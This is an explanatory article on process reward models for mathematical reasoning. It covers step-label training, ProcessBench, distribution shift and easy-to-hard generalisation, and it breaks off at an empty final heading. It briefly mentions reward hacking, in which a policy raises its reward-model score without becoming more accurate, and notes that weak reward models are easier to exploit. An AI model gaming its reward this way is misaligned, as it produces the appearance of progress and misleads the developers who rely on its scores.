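# Generalisation of process reward models to prompts without labels

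## What a process reward model is and what a prompt without labels lacks

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that reads a worked solution to a problem and scores each step. Developers mainly use PRMs with large language models, which work through mathematical and scientific problems by writing out their reasoning line by line and often make mistakes. They use the step scores to pick the best of several attempts, or as the reward when training the language model to write better ones. An outcome reward model (ORM), an older and simpler design, gives one score to the whole solution.

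People usually train PRMs on problems whose steps someone has marked, or that at least have an answer key. The problems where a trustworthy score would be most useful tend to have neither. An open conjecture has no key, and in specialist fields the people able to mark a solution are few and expensive. The practical question of generalisation is whether a PRM trained on marked problems still gives meaningful scores on unmarked ones, and whether a language model can learn from those scores. Researchers call the problem text given to a language model a prompt. An unlabelled prompt is a problem for which the trainer has neither marks on the steps nor a known correct answer, or has them but leaves them out as an experiment.

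### One solution, scored

Researchers call the language model that writes the solutions the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes solution writing in these terms. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and the policy's action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An ORM gives a single reward after the last token, while a PRM gives one at the end of every step, which is often just the text between two line breaks.

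Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, printed the scores that their PRM gave to two solutions of a question from a Hungarian national school examination. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven; what is the 13th term? The seventh term must be zero, so the common difference is −3 and the answer is −18. One of the two solutions gets this wrong. The paper prints four of its steps:

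| Step | Text, shortened | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the common difference be d | 0.99 |
| 2 | The sum of the first six terms is 90 + 15d | 0.53 |
| 6 | Dividing by −6, d = −2 | 0.38 |
| 9 | The 13th term is 18 − 26 = −8 | 0.38 |

Six times 18 is 108, not 90, and the score drops at the line containing the 90 and stays low afterwards. An ORM trained for comparison gave this solution 0.84 and gave 0.73 to a solution ending in −18. The PRM scored the solution ending in −18 higher, with step scores of 0.99, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.93. However, the second step of that solution, as printed, gives the sum as 108 + 30d instead of 108 + 15d, and it still scored 0.85. Either the paper has a misprint or the PRM gave a high score to a false step.

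### Where the training signal comes from

A PRM learns from step labels, marks that say whether one step of one solution is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) states the usual training goal compactly. Let $r_t$ be the probability, according to the PRM, that step $t$ is correct, and let $j$ be the number of the first wrong step. Training adjusts the PRM to make

$$\log(1-r_j)+\sum_{t<j}\log r_t$$

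as large as possible, averaged over the marked solutions. For a solution without errors the first term drops out and the sum runs over every step. Steps after the first error play no part, because it is unclear what it would mean for a step to be correct once it rests on a false one.

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 800,000 labels, made by people paid to mark each step of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The markers could see each problem's final answer. In principle, though, a person can notice that 6 × 18 is not 90 without an answer key, so people could be paid to mark solutions even to a problem that nobody has solved.

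To avoid the cost of human marking, Shao and colleagues automated it. Their method cuts a solution off after a step and has a language model, the completer, finish it several times from there (eight times, in their data). It then compares each final answer with the reference answer, which is the known correct answer to the problem. A hard label calls the step good if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer, while a soft label records the fraction that do. If three of the eight reach it, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Statisticians call this kind of estimate by random sampling a Monte Carlo estimate. The method produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 to MATH, the set of competition problems from which PRM800K also draws. It can't label solutions to a problem that has no reference answer.

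It also eats computing time. Ten steps with eight continuations each means generating 80 continuations for every problem, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, point out. By their count, collecting such labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. Their alternative, the implicit PRM, uses only outcome labels, which record whether a whole solution ends in the right answer. Take two copies of a language model and freeze one of them as a reference. Train the other so that

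$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

is high for solutions $y$ that end correctly and low for those that do not. Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities of the text under the trained and the frozen copy, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Add up the part of the sum that belongs to one step and you have a score for that step, although nobody ever marked it.

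Yuan and colleagues also prove that the running total up to step $t$ equals $\beta\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{r/\beta}$, where the average runs over all the ways in which the frozen copy might continue. This is an average of future rewards weighted towards the best continuations, and it lies between the plain average (which a soft label estimates) and the maximum (which a hard label estimates). The identity doesn't guarantee that the step scores are good, because it holds for any pair of models, however well trained, and it averages the model's own reward, which may be wrong. The quality of the scores has to be tested by experiment. In the experiments, with 33,000 problems and eight solutions to each, they beat a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd at choosing between solutions to MATH problems, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further gain.

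*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder method. It labels every step correct if the final answer is right and wrong if it is not. Many of these labels are false, since a solution that ends in a wrong answer may have started well. The model therefore has a third output besides "right" and "wrong", a buffer that absorbs some of the doubtful labels during training.

In paper titles, "without process labels" means only that the individual steps are not labelled. Both the implicit PRM and FreePRM still check the final answer of every training solution against a reference answer, so neither can produce training examples this way from a prompt that has no reference answer. Models can also generate their own labels, but that approach has other problems.

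### Correct so far, or still able to finish

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of model that are both called process reward models. One is trained on labels from human annotators, who judge whether a step is correct as written. The other is trained on Monte Carlo labels, which predict whether the right answer can still be reached from that step. That prediction depends on which model completes the solution, and a model trained on such labels is closer to what reinforcement learning calls a value model.

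A step's label can be wrong in either direction. A correct opening to a very difficult problem is labelled "bad" if all eight continuations fail. A wrong step is labelled "good" if the completer recovers from it, or reaches the right answer by luck, even once. If that happens one time in ten, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, so the hard label will be wrong more often than not. Shao and colleagues saw something like this when they checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time with four continuations per step, and agreement fell as they added more.

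Implicit PRMs aim to measure a third quantity, the change in value that a step brings. Yuan and colleagues define a step's reward this way, so a correct step that leaves the chance of success unchanged earns about zero.

### From step scores to a choice or a reward

Choosing between whole solutions requires a single score for each. The common methods are to take the lowest step score, multiply all the step scores together, or use the score of the last step. If each score is the probability that its step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But the product favours shorter solutions, as Lightman and colleagues noted. Even if every step is correct, ten steps scored at 0.98 each give a product of 0.82, and forty give 0.45.

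Zhang and colleagues argue that taking the product or the minimum of Monte Carlo scores makes little sense. In a flawless solution to a hard problem, the completer's chance of success might climb from 0.3 after the first step to 0.5, 0.8 and finally 1. The minimum is then 0.3 and the product 0.12, both low only because the problem was hard at the outset. The last score, 1, already takes the earlier steps into account. In their tests, the last score did best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a language model. They also found that in several public PRMs the lowest score fell on the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so these models work much like ORMs.

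Reranking uses each solution's score to choose an answer. Best-of-n samples n solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The usual baseline is majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer and uses no reward model. In one *Math-Shepherd* experiment, with 256 samples per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model, majority voting solved 45.4% of 500 MATH problems, best-of-n with the PRM 47.0%, and weighted voting 48.1%.

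The other use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a solution, the PRM gives a reward after each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its reward. In 2023, Shao and colleagues used this method to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Other results from that time were less positive. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, PRM rewards improved performance on GSM8K but worsened it on MATH, and the method of combining step scores made a large difference. Training also risks reward hacking, in which the policy's PRM score rises but its accuracy does not. Reranking carries a milder form of this risk.

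### Measuring a PRM: ProcessBench

Best-of-n accuracy tests only indirectly whether a model can find wrong steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly, and papers from 2026 still report results on it. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve language models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model being tested must name the first wrong step or declare that there is none. In one example, the problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The model should name that step as the first error, whatever the later steps contain.

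People with doctoral-level mathematics marked the solutions, and a solution stayed in the test only if three of at most five markers agreed on its first error. This rule removed about 30% of the solutions. The markers hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions and answers. The standard test of whether a PRM can judge steps therefore covers only problems that somebody had already solved.

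The test reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds exactly the first error, and the share of correct solutions that it clears. The GSM8K part has 207 flawed solutions and 193 correct ones. The public Math-Shepherd model located the error in 32.4% of the flawed ones, which is 67, and cleared 91.7% of the correct ones, which is 177. The F1 score is

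$$\frac{2\times 32.4\times 91.7}{32.4+91.7}=47.9,$$

well below the ordinary average of 62. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a PRM cannot earn a good score by approving nearly everything. One that approved every solution would score zero.

Judging steps by their scores also requires a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5. For two Skywork PRMs, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K and kept it for the harder collections. On OlympiadBench, the larger PRM scored 22.9 with the GSM8K cut-off and 27.1 with the best cut-off for OlympiadBench. Finding the best cut-off requires labels, so for unlabelled prompts one chosen on other data is often the only option.

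A PRM's score on ProcessBench depends heavily on its training labels. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of label. Its average F1 was 40.1 with 860,000 Monte Carlo examples, 46.5 when a language model labelled the same solutions, and 56.5 with 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K. FreePRM, which uses copied outcome labels, reached 53.0. The order reversed when Zhang and colleagues used their three PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9%, the one trained on the language model's labels 65.3%, and the one trained on human labels 64.9%, all slightly below majority voting at 66.2%. These gaps are small, but we would expect the reversal if Monte Carlo labels teach a model to predict final answers and human labels teach it to find mistakes.

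The experts also found wrong steps in solutions with the right final answer. The share of these solutions with a wrong step rose with the difficulty of the problems, from 3.5% for GSM8K to 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Even where a reference answer exists, then, labels derived from it are a poor guide to whether the steps are correct.

### Two kinds of shift

An unlabelled prompt has no reference answer, so a trainer cannot make Monte Carlo labels or outcome labels for it, or compute a verifiable reward by checking the final answer against the reference. A PRM trained on other data will still score every step, but the trainer cannot tell from the scores alone whether they are accurate.

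Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, separate two ways in which such a transfer can fail. In prompt shift, the problems differ from those the reward model saw in training. They tested this by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles marked by the same people. In response shift, the problems are of the same kind but the answers come from a different source, such as another language model or a later version of the same one. They tested this by keeping the prompts and having a different model write the answers. Implicit reward models, which use the same log-ratio as the implicit PRM, did worse than explicitly trained ones under both shifts. Over a wider set of shifted tests, the mean drop in accuracy was 3% and the largest was 7%. The data were chat and summaries, so the step-by-step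 case may differ.

Response shift does occur in mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, best-of-n with the Math-Shepherd PRM beat majority voting on MATH, 37.3% to 35.1%. After reinforcement learning improved the policy, majority voting beat best-of-n with the same PRM, 42.3% to 41.1%. Shao and colleagues concluded that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy. They also suspected response shift when a PRM trained on their automatic labels reranked solutions better than one trained on PRM800K, because PRM800K consists of solutions by GPT-4 and they were judging solutions by much weaker models. However, their dataset was four times as large, which could also explain the result.

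An unlabelled prompt often brings both shifts at once. The prompts shift because problems that lack labels tend to be harder, newer or from a different subject than the labelled ones. The solutions shift because the policy writes longer solutions and makes different mistakes on these problems, and if it is also training on the scores, it keeps changing. But when a researcher hides the labels of ordinary benchmark problems, there may be no prompt shift, so success in that test is weak evidence that the reward model will work on problems nobody could have labelled.

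### Two calculations

Hard prompts cause trouble even for a PRM that transfers perfectly. Suppose that a developer keeps every solution that the PRM passes. Let $p$ be the policy's accuracy, the share of its solutions that are correct. Let $a$ be the rate at which the PRM passes correct solutions and $b$ the rate at which it passes wrong ones. By Bayes' rule the share of kept solutions that are correct is

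$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, 87% of the kept solutions are correct on problems where the policy is right 60% of the time, but only 19% are correct on problems where it is right 5% of the time. A developer who trained the policy on the kept solutions to the harder problems would be using about four wrong solutions for every correct one. The proportion of correct solutions falls because the policy produces far more wrong ones on these problems, even though $a$ and $b$ are unchanged. To get back to 87%, $b$ would have to fall from 20% to 0.7%. Choosing the best of a few samples doesn't fix this either, since eight independent attempts at 5% each have only a 34% chance of including a correct solution.

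The developer also can't detect the danger from the scores. Without labels, the developer sees only the share of solutions that pass, which is about 24% on the hard problems. A stricter PRM with $a=0.36$ and $b=0.05$ would also pass about 24% on problems where the policy is right 60% of the time, but 92% of the solutions it kept would be correct.

The other calculation concerns length. Suppose that a solution passes only if every step does, and that the PRM wrongly flags 3% of correct steps. If the false alarms are independent, a correct solution with ten steps passes with probability $0.97^{10}$, or 74%, and one with forty steps passes with probability $0.97^{40}$, or 30%. Independence is a pessimistic assumption. A PRM that wrongly flags a particular phrasing will flag it repeatedly in the same solution, and the same number of false alarms rejects fewer solutions when they are concentrated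 in a few. False alarms also reject wrong solutions, so the kept solutions need not get worse as they get longer. But fewer solutions will be kept, and the longer a correct solution is, the more likely it is to be rejected.

In the *ProcessBench* tests, one public PRM, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, accepted 99.0% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 43.1% of the correct OlympiadBench ones. Length seems to explain only part of this gap. The solutions average 5.1 and 8.7 steps respectively. If false alarms were independent and equally frequent per step on both datasets, the extra steps would lower the acceptance rate from 99% to about 98%. To reach 43%, the false-alarm rate per step has to rise from roughly 0.2% to 9%, so this PRM misjudged individual correct steps far more often on the harder problems.

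## From easy mathematics to hard mathematics

Step labels are easiest to get for easy problems, so an obvious plan is to train a PRM on easy problems and use it on hard ones.

### Fresh exam questions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* includes an early test of a PRM on unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's researchers took recent questions from the American Advanced Placement (AP) school exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, and from AMC10 and AMC12, two mathematics competitions for school students. A version of GPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to each question. An ORM and a PRM, both trained on MATH problems, then each picked the solution it scored highest. The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the rows of its table add up to 234, which also fits the overall percentages.

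| Exam | Questions | ORM, best of 100 | PRM, best of 100 | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC10/12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam. It beat majority voting by two questions in physics, three in calculus, five in chemistry and about 17 in the AMC competitions. Most of the gain therefore came on the AMC questions, which were the closest to the training data because MATH takes many of its problems from the same competitions.

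The paper claims only that the PRM can tolerate "a modest amount of distribution shift", and the set-up supports no more than that. The same GPT-4 model wrote the solutions for training and for testing, so there was little response shift. The AP questions were not especially hard either, since majority voting solved between 72% and 82% of them without a reward model. The questions were new in that the exams appeared after OpenAI had compiled GPT-4's training text, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The test is therefore good evidence against memorisation, but little evidence of what happens as problems get harder.

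### Labels on the easy levels only

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, deliberately varied the difficulty of problems from MATH, which grades them from level 1 to level 5. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and used the problems, worked solutions and answers. From levels 4 and 5 they used only the questions. They wanted to imitate a world with many solved problems and some important unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize Problems.

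Sun and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model specialised in mathematics. They used two training sets, the easy part of PRM800K, with its human step labels, and the easy part of MetaMath, a collection of solutions written by ChatGPT, with automatic step labels from Math-Shepherd. In both cases they trained the policy and the reward model on easy problems only, and tested on MATH500, the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had held out. The reported percentages imply that 238 of these are easy and 262 are hard.

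Both groups of problems come from one dataset, and level 4 is only one step up from level 3. Sun and colleagues also had the answers to the hard problems, and hid them from most of the training but not all of it. They chose when to stop each reinforcement learning run by its accuracy on 500 validation problems drawn uniformly from MATH, which would include hard ones. A developer whose prompts really had no labels could not choose a stopping point this way.

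### Is judging easier than solving?

The plan relies on an old observation in computer science that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, you can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors together, but finding the factors of a very large number may be infeasible. Sun and colleagues argue that a model trained on easy problems to evaluate solutions may therefore handle harder problems better than one trained on them to write solutions, and that the first model can then guide the second. Scoring each step should help, because the small steps that make up a long solution can also appear in easier problems. Expanding 5x = 2(3x − 7) into 5x = 6x − 14 is the same step in a level 2 problem as in a level 5 problem.

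This argument has a gap. The computer-science results compare the effort of checking an answer to a problem with the effort of finding one, and they do not concern learning. A checker trained on easy examples need not transfer to hard problems any better than a solver trained on the same examples, and only experiments can show whether it does.

Checking an answer is not always easier than writing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a counterexample with graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Writing down two graphs with different structures is trivial, because giving them different numbers of lines is enough. Deciding whether two given graphs have the same structure can be much harder. Writing is easier here because many answers would do and the writer needs only one, while the judge has to deal with any answer it is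 given. Proofs are somewhat similar. At the other extreme, if a problem has a single correct answer, anyone who can solve it can check an answer by solving the problem and comparing. But a judge that checks only in this way is no use on problems it can't solve.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 general-purpose models as both solvers and judges, on a set of problems that included 2,347 in mathematics. Each judge reasoned in writing about a solution, without a reference answer, and then accepted or rejected it. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions, which suggests that judging draws on much the same knowledge as solving. The relationship was roughly linear on problems of medium difficulty and disappeared on easy ones.

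Still, a model can be reasonably good at judging solutions to problems that it almost never solves. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark solutions to recent olympiad problems. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested, wrote only 4 fully correct solutions in 72 attempts. When it judged whole solutions, its average accuracy over correct and flawed ones was 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scales are different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the model is better at judging solutions than at writing them.

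### Choosing between solutions

In Sun and colleagues' reranking experiments, PRMs and ORMs trained on the easy part of PRM800K did about equally well, with the PRMs slightly ahead on hard problems. An outcome and process reward model (OPRM), trained on outcome and process data together, did best. It scores each step, like a PRM, and also scores whether the final answer is correct.

They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on balanced sets, half correct and half incorrect, so that guessing would score 50%:

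| Model | Accuracy on single steps | Accuracy on final answers |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| PRM | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| OPRM | 79.8% | 74.4% |

(The paper labels two of these rows as the ORM, but its text shows that the row with 80.4% is the PRM.) The PRM was good at finding bad steps but not very good at telling whether a solution had reached the right answer. The OPRM found bad steps nearly as well as the PRM and judged answers slightly better than the ORM. Adding outcome data did not help with the Math-Shepherd labels, probably because those labels already come from final answers.

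Step labels may not be essential to the transfer. Sun and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the PRM's than with the final-answer labels used to train it. The ORM had apparently learned to detect bad steps without any step labels. They conclude that models trained without explicit step labels can also transfer from easy to hard problems.

Using the scores for weighted voting worked better than using them for best-of-n, whereas earlier work had found little difference. Sun and colleagues suspect that their weaker base model, working on difficult problems, made the reward model less reliable and so easier to exploit. One of their examples shows how weighted voting can help. A robot travels 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours, and the task is to find the length of a hallway that it travels in 90 seconds at the same speed. The speed is 400 metres an hour, so the answer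 is 10 metres. The policy gave 36 metres in 139 of its solutions and 10 metres in 99. One of the wrong solutions set 1/2.5 equal to x/90, mixing kilometres with metres and hours with seconds.

Majority voting picks 36, which 139 solutions gave, over the correct answer, 10, which 99 gave. Weighted voting picks 10, because the OPRM's scores added up to 23.7 for the solutions that gave 10 and 11.3 for those that gave 36. For weighted voting to pick 10, the 99 correct solutions needed an average score more than 139/99, or about 1.4, times that of the solutions that gave 36. The averages were 0.24 and 0.08, a ratio of almost 3. In best-of-n, a single wrong solution with an unusually high score is enough to make the final answer wrong, and drawing more samples gives more chances for one to appear.

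Even the solutions with the right answer averaged only 0.24, so a developer who kept only solutions scoring above 0.5 would have thrown away many correct ones. Reranking needs only the relative scores of solutions to the same problem. If a harder problem cut every score in half, best-of-n and weighted voting would make the same choices, but a fixed cut-off would not. Success at reranking is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that a PRM can be used to decide which solutions to accept.

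The best reranking result on MATH500 was 52.5%, from a 34-billion-parameter model with 1,024 samples per problem. Majority voting over 256 samples from 34-billion-parameter policies trained on easy problems reached 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on the training data. The difference may come partly from the larger number of samples used for reranking. A reward model with only 7 billion parameters could still improve the choices of a 34-billion-parameter policy.

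Weighted voting also beat majority voting by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators generalise from easy to hard better than generators do. The margin shows that the reward model is useful on levels it was not trained on. But weighted voting cannot improve on the majority answer when that answer is already right, as it often is on easy problems. The margin could therefore be wider on hard problems even if the reward model were less accurate there.

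The OPRM transferred best in algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability. A plausible explanation is that algebra mistakes often occur in a single line, where a model that scores each step can detect them, while a counting argument can be wrong because it omits a case, an error that may not appear in any single line.

### Training on the scores

Reranking does not change the policy. Sun and colleagues also used the easy-trained PRM as a reward for training 7-billion-parameter policies on prompts that included hard questions. They compared several algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In PPO, the policy writes new solutions throughout training and is adjusted according to their rewards. DPO trains the policy on pairs of solutions, one better than the other, and they repeated it for several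 rounds with new solutions.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with a single attempt per problem. The third column shows what reward, if any, the policy received for hard problems during training.

| Data | Method | Reward on hard problems | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before reinforcement learning | – | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| PRM800K | PPO | No hard problems used | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
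| PRM800K | PPO | PRM scores only | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| PRM800K | PPO | Reference answers | 42.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| MetaMath | Before reinforcement learning | – | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| MetaMath | PPO | No hard problems used | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| MetaMath | PPO | PRM scores only | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath | PPO | Reference answers | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| MetaMath | Iterative DPO | No hard problems used | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
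| MetaMath | Iterative DPO | PRM scores only | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |
| MetaMath | Iterative DPO | Reference answers | 47.9 | 12.2 | 29.2 |

The paper's headline figure of 34.0% beats the 33.0% that Math-Shepherd reached by reinforcement learning on problems from every level, although Math-Shepherd started from a different model. But adding hard prompts scored only by the PRM raised PPO's accuracy on hard problems by less than one percentage point, from 14.1% to 14.9% with one dataset and from 15.3% to 16.0% with the other. Each gain amounts to two of the 262 hard problems. The standard error of an accuracy near 15% on that many problems is about 2.2 percentage points, so gains this small could easily be chance. The policies also solved eight and seven more easy problems, respectively. Most of the improvement was therefore on easy problems, and it may not have come from the unlabelled hard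 prompts.

The improvement in the runs with hard problems may not have come from the hard prompts at all. According to the paper's table, the PPO runs without hard problems used only final answers as the reward, while the runs with hard problems also used the PRM. The PRM scores could have helped by giving the policy better feedback on the easy problems. A PPO run on easy problems with the PRM would settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

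The DPO rows offer a cleaner comparison, since both runs used the PRM. Without hard problems, DPO matched PPO's best result of 34.0% overall and 16.0% on hard problems, so reaching the headline accuracy did not require hard prompts. When hard prompts scored only by the PRM were added to the training, accuracy on hard problems fell from 16.0% to 10.7%, a loss of 14 problems. This run appears only in the fuller table in the paper's appendix, and it is hard to interpret. Under the paper's stated rule, two solutions form a training pair only if their total scores differ by more than 1. The PRM's score lies between 0 and 1, so no pair could qualify on a problem without a reference answer. The run must have used some other rule, which the paper does not describe.

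The paper also reports that PRM training with easy labels beat training with reference answers to every problem. The table supports this, but the comparison runs were weak. After PPO with reference answers to hard problems, the policies did worse on hard problems than before any reinforcement learning, falling from 12.2% to 10.7% and from 14.9% to 13.4%. *Let's Verify Step by Step* offers a possible explanation. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking one more solution wrong teaches the policy little, whereas a PRM can still give credit for the steps before the error. This advantage should shrink with stronger policies, which solve more of the problems.

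PPO also changed the policies' writing style. One test question gives a cube with a volume of one cubic foot and asks for its surface area in square inches. Before PPO, the policy trained on PRM800K answered in a few ordinary sentences. Afterwards, it wrote a string of tiny steps, most of them beginning with "So". Both versions answered 6, without converting feet to inches; the correct answer is 864. Sun and colleagues suggest that this large change in style might explain why PPO worked so well on this dataset. The change is also a response shift, because the PRM had been trained on solutions that looked quite different.

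### Solvers trained on easy problems

In Sun and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, solvers trained on easy problems solved only one or two fewer hard test problems than solvers trained on hard ones. The gap should be wider if evaluators generalise better than solvers. With PRM800K solutions, the model solved 12.2% of the hard problems after training on easy ones, 13.0% after training on hard ones, and 9.9% after training on both. With MetaMath, the figures were 14.9%, 15.3% and 13.7%. The gap was larger for the 34-billion-parameter model on MetaMath, which scored 35.4% over all levels after training on everything and 32.2% after training on easy problems alone.

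Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied solvers much more broadly. They trained language models on easy questions or on hard ones and tested both on hard questions. The measure was the supervision gap recovered,

$$\text{SGR}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}},$$

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions after training on easy data, on hard data or on none. If a model scores 50% untrained, 60% after hard data and 58% after easy data, the SGR is 80%.

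The tests covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge puzzles, and GSM8K word problems. Difficulty was defined in several ways, including by school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps. In GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven. The main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, whether the model had ten examples in its prompt or was fine-tuned on 160. A wider gap in difficulty lowered the SGR somewhat. On college science questions, it was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade.

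A high SGR can mean that easy data is very useful, or that hard data adds so little that there is hardly any gap to recover. Hase and colleagues favour the explanation that the model already has the relevant knowledge from its original training, and a few examples of any difficulty are enough to bring it out. If so, the same could be true of reward models. A PRM trained on level 3 algebra may do well on level 5 because Llemma had already been trained on plenty of advanced mathematics. This gives more reason for confidence on familiar kinds of problem than on problems beyond anything in the original training text. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, where no amount of human effort can produce reliable labels.

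The claim that evaluators generalise better than solvers is therefore unproven. To test it, one would train evaluators on easy and on hard problems, train solvers the same way, and compare how much each one's performance drops without the hard labels. The reranking results support the weaker but still useful claim that an evaluator trained on easy problems can improve the answers of a solver trained on the same problems.

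Later work on solvers is divided. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute both earlier papers. They measured difficulty by what language models find hard, using the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives every model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and every question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$, chosen so that

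$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

fits the observed results as well as possible. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance of answering it. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each benchmark into ten equal groups, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. As the gap widened the benefit faded, and in some cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

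Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty mostly match model difficulty poorly. In MATH, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with their estimate of difficulty. MATH's official levels did separate the problems for Llemma, which started at 28.2% on the easy ones and 12.2% on the hard ones. For an experiment built on those levels, a more serious worry is that levels 3 and 4 are neighbours, because Kordi and colleagues saw the best transfer between neighbouring groups.

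Their results are limited as evidence about PRMs. They trained only solvers, by imitation of correct answers, and each of their MATH groups held about 130 problems. The models had also already been instruction-tuned, so there may have been little ability left for a few more examples to bring out. Results from other training methods are more favourable. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small planning problems improved performance on larger ones for every method except plain imitation, and reinforcement learning did best. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examined on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model gives feedback on each token the policy writes. Training only on GSM8K problems or only on very difficult ones produced large improvements, with final averages less than two points apart. A mixture of difficulties generally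 did better than either extreme.

### Weak labels are a different problem

Easy-to-hard generalisation is easy to confuse with weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied in 2023. They trained a stronger model on labels from a weaker model to test whether the stronger model could become more accurate than the weaker one. Those labels cover the hard problems, but some are wrong. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are reliable but cover only the easier problems.

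The weak-to-strong approach to training a PRM would have undergraduates, or a small language model, mark the steps of olympiad proofs as well as they could. The PRM might then learn to repeat their mistakes. The easy-to-hard approach would have them mark solutions to school problems, which they can do properly, and rely on the PRM to generalise to olympiad proofs. Its training data might then lack the kinds of error that occur in hard proofs.

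In a small comparison, Hase and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels, assuming that hard questions get wrong labels twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy data gave better results on hard college questions. In another test, they assumed that hard labels cost twice as much and found that a fixed budget was more often than not better spent on easy questions. Both tests concerned solvers answering multiple-choice questions, so the break-even point for step labels could be quite different.

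### Stronger models and harder problems

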